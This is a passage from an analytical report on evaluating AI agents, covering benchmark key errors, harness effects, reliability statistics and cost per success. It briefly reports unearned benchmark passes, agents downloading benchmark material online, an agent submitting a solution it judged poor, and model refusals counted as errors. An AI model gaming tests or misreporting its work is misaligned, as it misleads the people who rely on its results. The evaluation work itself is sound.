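Some widely used benchmarks have far more errors than that. Rabanser and colleagues report that a 2025 review by Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were much more accurate on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set. The agents' stated confidence also matched their results better, because an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident when the key is wrong. Their consistency between runs didn't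 reliably improve.

Removing faulty tasks leaves a smaller sample, which supports a weaker claim. A perfect score on 50 sound, independent tasks would support a claim of at least 94% reliability, while a perfect score on 26 supports only 89%.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes another review of the airline tasks, with both human and automated checks. In the automated version, a model reads the record of a failed attempt, the airline's policy and the answer key, then judges whether the agent made a mistake or the key conflicts with the policy or the database. This is a sensible way to find correct work that a benchmark rejects. But the procedure skips attempts that passed, so it can't find wrong work that the benchmark accepts, which is the more dangerous kind of error for a claim of high reliability.

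Sediqin and colleagues checked recorded passes by rerunning the scoring scripts on the saved results. Across their five models, the benchmark had recorded 102 passes on tasks whose scripts they could rerun, and 36 of these came out as failures. Each script produced the same result every time they reran it, so random variation in the scoring can't explain the disagreement.

They also traced where each answer came from. In some passing runs, the correct value didn't appear in anything the agent had read or in the output of any program it had run. They count such a pass as unearned, though they note that it doesn't prove the agent intended to cheat, and a model could work out some values in its reasoning without running a program. A third check compared the agent's final claim with the real outcome. Of 84 recorded passes on the 50 tasks that all five models repeated, 50 also passed the second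 scoring, 34 of those were stable, and 19 passed every check. Ten of the 84 failed only because their scripts couldn't run again, and leaving those out gives 19 of 74.

A model used as a checker can also change its verdict when it grades the same submission again, as the judge did for six of the 40 ShellBench submissions it graded repeatedly. Koc and colleagues' comparison with human graders suggests that the judge's fail verdicts are less trustworthy than its pass verdicts. The human graders confirmed its verdict on 186 of the 198 sampled criteria that it passed, but on only 64 of the 80 that it failed.

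Small errors in judging single criteria add up when an attempt must meet all of them. If a judge had an independent 2% chance of wrongly failing each criterion an agent met, an agent that met all eight of a task's criteria every time would pass only 85% of the time, and would pass three times in a row only 62% of the time. Readers could easily blame the agent for inconsistency that came from the judge.

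### Why testing alone can't show extreme reliability

Safety engineers knew the limits of this kind of testing long before AI agents existed. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a standard from civil aviation. Software that just met this standard would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. Running one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take 114 years.

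Engineers had hoped to shorten testing by fixing bugs as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed its first bug, and on 0.08% after they removed its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target once 23 bugs were fixed, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

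Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in tests of a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the estimated average time to the next failure rose by a factor of 3.7, while total testing time rose by a factor of 11.7. The bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. Each repair might also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out by testing requires running the repaired program for a long time.

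Both papers are about conventional software. AI agents differ from it in some ways that make high reliability easier to show and in others that make it harder. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs in normal use but can be tested quickly. A flight computer may process ten inputs a second, so tests can't easily run faster than normal use. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure would fall to about 16 months. Many agents are closer to this case. Evaluators can run thousands of them at once, and at Koc and colleagues' estimated prices, 300,000 errands with GPT-6.1 Sol would cost about $57,000.

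The harder part is finding 300,000 different tasks and marking the answers correctly. Butler and Finelli note that deciding whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it. If writing and checking each task took one hour of human work, 300,000 tasks would take about 150 working years. Generating the tasks from templates would be much quicker, but would bring back the problem of tasks that pass or fail together. Littlewood and Strigini add that the tests must be statistically representative of real use, and that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

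Some critical jobs don't need extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where people already fail fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. For jobs that do need extreme reliability, engineers have proposed three other sources of confidence.

A record of safe operation is one source of evidence for high reliability. *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety* (Strigini and Fenton, 1996) states that nobody can soundly demonstrate very high dependability before software goes into use. A company whose agent makes 1,000 payments a day would reach 300,000 in ten months, all on the work that matters. But it bears the cost of any failures in the meantime. If the true failure rate were one in 1,000, the agent would make a wrong payment about once a day, and the record would be worthless if nobody noticed these errors.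 The evidence also applies only while the model, the harness and the work stay much the same.

Without some further reason to trust an agent, a year without failures gives only about even odds of another. Suppose someone starts with no idea of the agent's success rate and treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n attempts without a failure, the chance that the next n will all succeed is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one in two.

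Evidence about a system's design can supply that reason. For ordinary software, this evidence may include a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining different kinds of evidence lets engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but they conclude that the improvement isn't enough. Design evidence is probably weaker still for a language model, because nobody wrote down the rules by which it chooses its next step.

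Another approach is to restrict what the system can do, so that safety depends less on the part that is hard to verify. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that engineers should design life-critical systems from the start so that their reliability can be analysed, for example by keeping the number of interacting parts small. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how a suitable structure can reduce the calculation to simple arithmetic.

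For example, suppose an agent prepares payments, and a short separate program blocks any payment over a fixed limit or to an account that isn't on an approved list. Tests show that the agent attempts a forbidden payment at most once in 1,000 times. Engineers have examined the blocking program and think there is at most a 1% chance that it contains any fault. A forbidden payment can go through only if the agent attempts one and the program is faulty, so the chance is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. Showing the same thing by testing the whole system would take about 300,000 attempts.

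Multiplying the two numbers is reasonable because a program with no faults will block every forbidden payment, whatever the agent does. It would not be reasonable if the safeguard were another complex system that sometimes fails. Butler and Finelli explain that separately written programs may fail on the same inputs, and that no practical experiment can show that they fail independently when failure rates are very low. A second AI model used as the safeguard has the same problem, since two models may misread the same instruction.

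A blocking program also stops only the failures its rules describe. It can prevent a payment of $1 million to a stranger, but not a payment of $900 to an approved supplier who was owed $90. For mistakes within the permitted limits, the company still has to rely on testing and its operating record.

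## How much of a score belongs to the harness?

A program that blocks forbidden payments is one part of a harness, the software around the model. Other parts determine what the model can see and do, how long it can work and what happens when something breaks. Changing them can move the same model's score by anywhere from a few percentage points to dozens.

### What a harness supplies

At its simplest, a harness runs a loop in which the model chooses an action, the harness carries it out and returns the output, and the model chooses again. The harness also supplies instructions and tools. Claude Code and Codex, the coding harnesses from Anthropic and OpenAI, have much longer instructions than a simple loop needs, including one to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

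Such instructions can backfire. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan in Claude Code, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, though there was no user to reply. People mostly use these harnesses interactively, but METR's agents work alone.

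A model can use information from its earlier steps only if the harness makes it available. On a long task, the record of those steps can grow too long for the model to take in at once, so the harness has to drop, summarise or store some of it elsewhere. An agent that has lost an earlier result may repeat the work or guess.

Limits on steps, tokens and time end some attempts before the agent submits anything. In their study of scientific coding, Hamdi and colleagues gave each agent two million tokens and two hours. Kimi K3 solved one task on all five attempts when it had to answer in a single response, but in OpenHands, an open-source coding harness, it ran out of tokens on all five attempts at the same task.

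Harnesses also handle errors differently. If a request to the model times out, one harness may retry it while another ends the attempt. METR added such retries to Claude Code and Codex before testing them.

Retrying a task changes what a score means, while resending a lost request barely affects it. If a harness makes three undisclosed attempts at each task and selects the result with a perfect checker, a model that succeeds 60% of the time on every task will give users a 94% pass rate. That figure accurately describes the product, but a reader would greatly overestimate the model. METR's Triframe harness does something similar at every step. Several copies of the model propose actions, other copies rate them, and the harness carries out only the top-rated action.

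A harness may also send a request to a second model when the first refuses or is unavailable. If the first model refuses 10% of tasks and the second completes 60% of those, the second model adds 6 percentage points to the score.

### ShellBench: 0.4% or 55%?

Koc and colleagues ran 11 of ShellBench's models in all five harnesses, which gave 55 pass rates. Differences between the models' averages accounted for 95.7% of the variation among those rates, and differences between the harnesses' averages accounted for 0.36%. The remaining 4.0% came from chance and from models that did unusually well or badly in a particular harness.

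These shares depend heavily on which models are compared. Suppose two models average 60% and 20%, and one harness adds 3 points to each while another takes 3 points away. The four scores are 63, 57, 23 and 17, and differences between the models account for 98% of the variation. If the weaker model is replaced with one that averages 58%, the scores are 63, 57, 61 and 55, and differences between the models account for only 10%, even though switching harness still changes each model's score by 6 points.

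ShellBench's 11 models ranged from 62.5% to 18.8%, so the differences between them were far larger than any effect of the harness. In the table, the first two rows are Koc and colleagues' figures, and the last two apply the same calculation to their published scores:

| Models compared | Share from model | Share from harness | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 | 95.7% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Top five | 65.6% | 16.5% | 17.9% |
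| Top four | 14.6% | 46.8% | 38.6% |
| Top three | 1.7% | 55.4% | 43.0% |

The model's share drops sharply between the second and third rows because the fifth model, Muse Wonder Full, averages 11 points less than the fourth. Someone choosing between GPT-6 Astra and a much weaker model can ignore the harness, but it matters more than the model in a choice among the top three, whose averages are within 1.1 points of each other.

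The harness share also counts only effects that the models have in common. In Claude Code, six of the 11 models scored below their own average and five scored above it. These shifts partly cancel, so the five harness averages all lie between 42.9% and 45.2%. The scores of individual models vary much more:

| Model | OpenClaw | Pi | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.4% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 55.4% |
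| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0% | 61.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.0% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60.0% | 54.6% | 61.1% | 63.7% | 54.1% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 48.7% | 56.0% | 44.6% | 49.4% | 38.1% |

Astra's largest lead over Fable is 4.7 points, in Codex. It also leads by 4.3 points in Pi but trails by 7.6 in Claude Code. Each model does best relative to the other in its own developer's harness, though neither gets its highest score there.

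Muse Wonder Full shifted the most, scoring 9.2 points lower in Claude Code than its average across harnesses. It left no files in 18.9% of those runs. It passed 47.0% of the rest, almost the same as its average, so the drop probably reflects some incompatibility rather than worse work. The same problem can't explain GPT-6.1 Sol's 8.2-point drop in Claude Code, because that model left no files in only 1% of runs. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which part of a harness causes a difference, since switching harness changes the instructions, tools and running environment together.

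The ranking of harnesses also depends on what counts as success. When the team rescored the work without the criteria on naming source files and on outdated information, Codex rose from fourth to first and OpenClaw fell from first to fourth. In eight of nine attempts at the dinner task in Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol failed only because it left out file names, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw. The top four harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other under the original criteria, so neither ranking is very informative.

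### ARC-AGI-3: 62.7% or 99.9%?

ShellBench compared five finished products, all of which had the basic equipment for an errand. The choice of harness can matter far more when one harness lacks something the task needs.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games whose rules and goals the agent has to work out for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores from September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

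According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. With effort set to none, there should have been little reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably came from keeping a fuller record of the game.

Some of the gap between the harnesses may reflect wasted moves rather than unsolved games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring used at the benchmark's launch in March 2026. For each level, the evaluator divides the number of actions a skilled first-time player needed by the number the agent needed, squares the result and caps it at 1. An agent that finished every level with 26% more actions than the player would score 63%, so Astra's lower score doesn't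 mean that it failed more than a third of the games.

### A common harness or the provider's own?

The two ARC-AGI-3 scores measure different things. If every model runs in the same harness, differences in their scores come from the models and how well each one suits that harness. If a model runs with its provider's settings, its score shows what a customer may get with the same settings.

People easily mistake a gain from the harness for a gain from the model. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without saying that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. That is still eight times Sol's score, but 37 points of the apparent improvement came from the change of harness.

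A shared harness isn't necessarily neutral. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official test had held GPT-5.6 Sol back. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness threw away Sol's reasoning after every action. With retained reasoning and condensed conversations, Sol's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 5's official 30.2%. That rise is nearly fivefold, so OpenAI's "tripled" probably refers to a different baseline. OpenAI and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, disagreed partly about whether the official test had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Claude's already had.

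François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, objects to harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark", but accepts general settings that are available to every customer, as long as the evaluator reports the settings and the cost. This distinction seems sensible, though he concedes that it may make comparisons between providers unequal, because their models then run under different settings.

Raghavendra and colleagues ran four models on SWE Atlas, their set of software-engineering tasks, using both each provider's own harness and a minimal one whose only tool is a command line. All four scored higher in the provider's harness, by 1.5 to 5.5 points. GPT-5.4 narrowly led Opus 4.7 in the providers' harnesses but narrowly trailed it in the minimal one (38.0% to 38.9%), though both gaps are within the margin of error.

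The average also combined opposite effects on different kinds of work. Opus 4.7 did better in Claude Code than in the minimal harness at reorganising code (48.6% against 38.6%), but worse at writing tests (38.5% against 43.3%). These differences are quite uncertain because there were only 70 reorganising tasks and 90 test-writing tasks.

METR found no clear advantage for the providers' harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, on its own tasks. Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct, a simple loop, in 50.7% of random resamples of the results. GPT-5 had a longer time horizon in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5% of resamples. Neither difference is statistically significant. Raising the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon.

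The comparison somewhat favours METR's harnesses. METR's preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 does better in Triframe, so each commercial harness was compared with the better of METR's two for that model. METR also says that its adaptations of Claude Code and Codex were rough, and that Codex might work better with GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 it didn't test. Still, the comparison is decent evidence that scores from a simple general-purpose harness don't seriously understate what these two models can do when they work alone.

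Small score differences between harnesses are also easy to confuse with chance. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that chance variation between single runs could account for reported improvements of two or three points.

### Finite-element coding: ever succeeding and always succeeding

A harness can raise an agent's chance of solving a task at least once without making the agent more consistent. Hamdi and colleagues tested six models on 17 tasks involving finite-element analysis, a standard method of simulating structures by dividing them into small pieces. Each model made five attempts at each task, first in a single response with no chance to run the code, and then in two harnesses. SimpleAgent, which they wrote, only lets the model run Python code and submit. OpenHands adds a command line, a web browser, planning tools and helper agents.

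| Model | pass@3: single response | pass@3: SimpleAgent | pass@3: OpenHands | pass^3: single response | pass^3: SimpleAgent | pass^3: OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.6% | 96.5% | 91.2% | 65.9% | 77.1% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.1% | 85.3% | 88.2% | 52.4% | 64.1% | 72.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 30.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.2% | 78.2% | 71.2% | 42.9% | 41.2% | 42.9% |
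| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.6% | 80.6% | 76.5% | 38.8% | 38.2% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.4% | 80.0% | 67.6% | 14.1% | 53.5% | 27.1% |

SimpleAgent raised GPT-5.6 Luna's chance of at least one success in three attempts by 10 points and left its chance of succeeding in all three almost unchanged. DeepSeek V4 Flash improved greatly on both measures. Kimi K3 did worse in OpenHands than with no harness. There are only 17 tasks, so one task going from always failing to always passing moves either measure by 5.9 points, and small gaps in the table are weak evidence of a real difference.

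OpenHands and SimpleAgent also ran under different conditions. Only agents in OpenHands had internet access, and some downloaded material from the benchmark's public repository, which holds tasks from an earlier edition. OpenHands agents also reached the token or time limit in 83 of 510 attempts, compared with nine of 510 for SimpleAgent, so a larger budget might have changed the result. SimpleAgent had its own disadvantage, because it accepted a program whenever the agent's last test run had finished without an error, even if the agent had edited the program since. Of the 15 failed submissions that contained such untested edits, 14 came from SimpleAgent.

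Adding a second model as a tester improved consistency more than the chance of at least one success. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, each working alone and unable to run its code, both had a pass@3 of 93.5%, but pass^3 was 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable. With Astra as programmer and Fable as tester, pass@3 was 97.6%, a gain of about 4 points, and pass^3 was 88.8%, a gain of 20 points over Astra alone and 9 over Fable alone. With the roles swapped, pass@3 was 91.8%, slightly lower than for either model alone, but pass^3 was 84.7%, still higher than for either.

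This is partly because pass@3 had little room to rise. On both measures, the better pairing closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between Astra alone and a perfect score.

### The computer the agent runs on

Memory and processing power also affect scores, even when the model and the harness stay the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest setting stopped an attempt as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources. The pass rate was 6 percentage points higher under the loosest setting, which had no cap.

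Fewer crashes explain only part of the rise in the pass rate. Tripling the allowance cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks but hardly changed the pass rate, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the cap then cut errors by another 1.6 points but raised the pass rate by almost 4 points, so at least half of that increase must have come from agents succeeding with methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a large collection of data-analysis software. With a tight limit, they run out of memory before writing any code of their own.

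The effect of extra memory depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench, whose bug fixes need less memory, giving agents five times as much raised the pass rate by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to doubt any lead of less than 3 points unless the evaluators documented and matched their set-ups. It has also noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because servers respond more slowly when they are busy, but it hasn't measured this.

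Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0. They also gave every task a time limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely or never reach. They now require all the attempts to be run again after any change to an agent's resources, but only regraded after a change to the checker.

### What to disclose about the harness

Reports should give each score for a model in a particular harness, as Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* does by listing each combination separately. They should also give the harness's version as well as its name, because its developer can change the instructions or tools in any release. Koc and colleagues give version numbers for all five of their harnesses and link to the exact releases.

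Reports should also list every change the evaluators made, including those that helped the agent. METR added messages telling its agents how much of their token budget was left, and it rescored some correct answers that its software had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks. Koc and colleagues instead ran every harness as shipped. They didn't test DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Hermes because the standard version of Hermes couldn't guarantee that requests would go to DeepSeek's own servers.

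Reasoning effort can matter as much as the choice of model. On ShellBench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 29.8% at its lowest effort to 48.9% at its highest, so it could rank above or below Claude Opus 5.5 depending on each model's setting. More effort doesn't always help. As effort increased, Gemini 4 Carbon fell from 61.3% to 46.0% in Pi but rose from 61.0% to 64.0% in Codex. Effort labels also aren't comparable between models, because "high" is the top of the three levels tested for some models and the middle one for others.

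A report should list the tools the agent had and whether it could reach the internet. It should also give the caps on tokens, steps, time and memory, and the number of attempts that reached each cap. Without those counts, a reader can't distinguish an agent that produces wrong results from one that needs higher caps.

A report should also count retries and fallbacks, and name the model that produced each final result. Most of the remaining errors in Terminal-Bench 4.0 are refusals and responses that exceed the length limit. A harness with a fallback model could turn some of those refusals into passes.

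Finally, readers need to know whether anyone tuned the harness on the test tasks. In tests with Duke University described by The Decoder, Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. If developers have adjusted a harness after seeing the test tasks, the score that matters to a customer is the one on tasks the developers hadn't seen.

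## What does a finished task cost in time and money?

The harness also changes what an attempt costs. Koc and colleagues estimate that one attempt at a ShellBench errand with GPT-6 Astra costs $0.60 in Pi and $1.94 in OpenClaw, although Astra passes slightly more often in Pi (65.3% against 62.4%). Harnesses differ in how much text they send to the model. Averaged over ten models, an attempt used about 192,000 input tokens in Pi and 500,000 in Claude Code. The average cost ranged from $0.29 in Pi to $0.53 in OpenClaw. A user also pays for failed attempts, so a finished errand costs more than an attempt.

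### Cost per attempt and cost per success

The cost per attempt is the average amount spent on one run, including tokens and any charges for tools or servers. The cost per success is all the money spent on attempts, failed ones included, divided by the number of successes. If an attempt costs c on average and a share p of attempts succeed, then

cost per success = c / p

Across all five harnesses, an attempt costs an estimated $1.10 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.19 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Dividing by their pass rates of 62.5% and 61.4% gives $1.76 per success for Astra and $0.31 for Sol.

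Koc and colleagues estimated these costs by multiplying the tokens in each run by the public prices on 18 November 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. Providers charge much less for input they have recently processed and kept (for Astra, $1 per million tokens instead of $10), and the team had to guess which tokens qualified for the lower price. The estimates leave out the cost of the judge that graded the results.

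The same formula can give the expected cost of finishing one particular task by retrying until it succeeds. Call that cost E. The first attempt costs c. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the user is back at the start with E still to pay. So

E = c + (1 − p)E, which gives E = c / p

This works only if every attempt has the same chance of success, checking is always accurate and free, and the user never gives up. Real work breaks these assumptions in several ways.

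Some tasks are beyond the agent, however often it tries. Astra failed all three attempts in about a quarter of ShellBench's sets, and a user who kept retrying those tasks might keep paying without ever getting a success. Suppose each attempt costs $1, and an agent always completes 75% of tasks and never completes the rest. With one attempt per task, each success costs $1.33. Allowing up to three attempts raises that to $2.00 without adding any successes, because every impossible task uses all three.

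The formula also gives the wrong answer when tasks differ in difficulty and the user wants all of them done. Suppose each attempt still costs $1, and the agent has a 90% chance of success on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. The pass rate is 50%, so c/p gives $2. But finishing an easy task costs $1.11 on average and finishing a hard one costs $10, so the average across all tasks is $5.56. The $2 figure is the correct cost per success when the agent tries each task once.

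A checker that accepts wrong results makes an agent look cheaper. If attempts cost $1 each and 60% succeed, the cost per accepted result is $1.67 with a perfect checker. If every result is accepted unchecked, the cost falls to $1.00, but 40% of the results are wrong. The cost per accepted result therefore means little without the checker's error rates, and it also excludes the damage that wrong results do.

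### Adding the cost of checking and repair

Suppose a person spends $10 worth of time checking each attempt, which is ten minutes at $60 an hour, and never makes a mistake. If the agent retries after each rejection, and h is the cost of a check, then

cost per accepted result = (c + h) / p

The table applies this to five of ShellBench's models:

| Model | Pass rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success | With a $10 check |
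|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | $0.014 | $0.07 | $53.27 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39.7% | $0.054 | $0.14 | $25.32 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | $0.19 | $0.31 | $16.60 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | $0.83 | $1.34 | $17.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | $1.10 | $1.76 | $17.76 |

A success costs 5.7 times as much with Astra as with Sol before checking, but 7% more once each result costs $10 to check. The same check takes Luna from the cheapest model to the most expensive by a wide margin, because the reviewer has to read more than five of its results to find a good one. Astra would be cheaper than Sol if a check cost more than about $51, but that depends on a 1.1-point difference between their pass rates, which is too small to rely on.

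The $10 figure is invented. Koc and colleagues didn't measure how long people would need to check the errands, but they suggest a follow-up in which outside reviewers would record how much checking and correcting each result needed. That information would be more useful than a more exact token price to anyone choosing among the top three models.

A reviewer who finds a mistake can also fix it instead of ordering another attempt. If a repair costs r on average, one attempt with checking and any necessary repair costs

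c + h + (1 − p)r

Repairing failures is cheaper than retrying whenever r is less than (c + h)/p. If a check costs $10 and the average repair costs $5, a finished errand with Sol costs $12.12 instead of $16.60. Many ShellBench failures would be quick to repair. In the dinner task, for example, most failed notes lacked only the file names, which a person could add in a minute or two. Other failures, such as a calculation that uses the wrong month's figures throughout, might leave nothing worth saving.

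If the person has to redo every failed errand from scratch, r is the cost of doing the errand by hand. Delegation then saves money only if that cost is more than (c + h)/p. For Sol with a $10 check, the threshold is $16.60, or about 17 minutes of the person's time. Shorter errands aren't worth delegating on these assumptions, even though the agent costs only 19 cents.

Agents can try to repair their own work, but this also costs money. In a 2024 study cited by Hamdi and colleagues, Olausson and colleagues found that letting a model fix its own code often brought only modest gains after accounting for the cost of the repairs. Repairs succeeded more often when a stronger model or a human programmer supplied the feedback.

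### How long the user waits

Elapsed time is the time between handing over a task and receiving the result, and a time horizon doesn't measure it. An agent might take 15 minutes or all night to do a job that takes a person four hours.

On ShellBench, the median run took 1.31 minutes in Pi, the fastest harness, and 2.86 minutes in OpenClaw, the slowest. Depending on the model, the slowest harness took 1.5 to 3.3 times as long as the fastest. Pi was also the cheapest harness for nine of the eleven models with cost estimates, and its average pass rate was almost identical to OpenClaw's, so spending more time and money generally did not lead to more successes.

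A median doesn't show how long the slowest runs take. Suppose 95% of runs take two minutes and the other 5% take an hour. The median is two minutes, and a user who needs only one result will rarely encounter a slow run. But a user who needs 20 results before starting the next step has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of waiting an hour. Reports should therefore also give a high percentile, such as the time within which 99% of runs finish.

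Time limits make it harder to report how long a task takes, because an attempt that reaches the limit has no finishing time. Hamdi and colleagues count these attempts as failures, which is the right choice for a user who can't wait longer. The pass rate is then the chance of success within the limit.

Leaving unfinished attempts out of the average time would make an agent look much faster than it is. Suppose 80 of 100 attempts finish in five minutes each, and the other 20 are stopped unfinished after an hour. The finished attempts average five minutes, but all 100 average 16 minutes. If cost is proportional to time, the 20 unfinished attempts also account for three-quarters of the total cost.

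Retries can run one after another (serially) or all at once (in parallel). The table compares the two for an agent that has a 60% chance of success on each attempt, takes ten minutes and costs $1. In both cases, the user allows three attempts and stops checking at the first success:

| | One after another | Three at once |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a success | 93.6% | 93.6% |
| Average spending on the agent | $1.56 | $3.00 |
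| Average spending with a $10 check | $17.16 | $18.60 |
| Average time the agents run | 15.6 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Longest time the agents run | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |

Running the attempts in parallel nearly doubles spending on the agent but raises the total cost by only 8% when checking is included, so users in a hurry may find it worth the money. It suits drafts and calculations much better than actions, because three agents working on the same refund at the same time could issue it three times.

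When people have to approve an agent's actions, waiting for approval may take up most of the elapsed time. If an agent works for three minutes but stops twice for approval, and each approval takes an hour, the user waits two hours and three minutes. A harness that worked twice as fast would save 90 seconds. The evaluator can separate the agent's working time from the time it spent waiting for approval, but a user planning a day's work needs the total.

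Discovering failures late can cause even longer delays. An agent with success rate p fails (1 − p)/p times on average before it succeeds. If an agent takes two minutes per attempt and succeeds 62.5% of the time, it fails an average of 0.6 times first. If each failure is discovered a day later, for instance when a customer complains, a correct result takes more than 14 hours on average. A checker that catches failures immediately would cut this to a few minutes without any improvement in the agent.

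### Comparing agents on cost and accuracy together

Evaluators can plot each agent's cost against its pass rate. An agent is on the cost-accuracy frontier if no other agent does at least as well for less money, or better for the same money. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argued for this comparison in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024). On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, they found that simple strategies such as retrying could match elaborate agents at a much lower cost. A leaderboard that reported only accuracy would not have shown this. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard later reported cost beside accuracy on a range of benchmarks.

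The table of checking costs lists the five models on ShellBench's frontier. Each of the other seven costs more than some model that passes more often. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $0.32 per attempt and passes 47.0%, but Sol costs less and passes more often.

Which models are on the frontier depends on the harness. In Pi, Fable drops off because Astra costs less and passes more often, and in Hermes the reverse happens. The pass rates behind these changes differ by a few points at most, so the frontier's shape is more informative than exactly which models are on it. The frontier rises steeply as far as Sol and is almost flat after that. Koc and colleagues estimate that 100 attempts with Astra would cost about $91 more than 100 with Sol and produce about one more success.

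Adding a $10 check to every attempt leaves the same five models on the frontier, because it raises each model's cost per attempt by the same amount. But it changes the model with the lowest cost per success from Luna to Sol. The frontier narrows the choice, but to pick a model from it, a user still needs to know the cost of checking and the value of a success.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) handles unequal tasks by calculating c/p separately for each problem. Because c/p is infinite for any problem that a model never solves, the paper includes a human expert as an alternative. It takes the lower of the model's c/p and the expert's fee for each problem, then averages over the problems.

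They applied this to models from 2024 and early 2025. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, a correct answer cost an average of $14.01 with GPT-4o and an expert available, and $2.03 with o3-mini and an expert. Most of the $14.01 is probably the expert's pay, because GPT-4o could solve few of the problems. On adding two-digit numbers, the reasoning model o1 cost about 400 times as much per correct answer as the small Llama-3.1-8B. Different kinds of model were therefore the best value for different kinds of problem, which a single ranking by accuracy or token price would not have shown.

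Erol and colleagues also tested voting over several attempts and having a model refine its own answer. In most cases, neither raised accuracy enough to justify its cost.

Their average is a lower limit on what a real user would pay, because it assumes the user already knows which problems the model can solve cheaply and sends the others straight to the expert. In practice, a user often learns that a model can't solve a problem only after paying for several failed attempts and for someone to check them. The calculation also assumes the expert is almost always right.

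### When there is no single point of success

METR's expenditure horizon, introduced in July 2026, suits work that someone can always improve, such as making a program run faster, which a pass-or-fail score describes poorly. The horizon is the budget at which a person's results overtake an agent's. Agents often find a few cheap improvements quickly and then slow down, while people keep making progress.

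METR tested its new metric on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains how METR estimated the cost of human progress. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours per 1% increase in speed, or about $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. Most of the contributors' time had gone into ideas that didn't work, so the figure includes the cost of failures, as a cost per success should.

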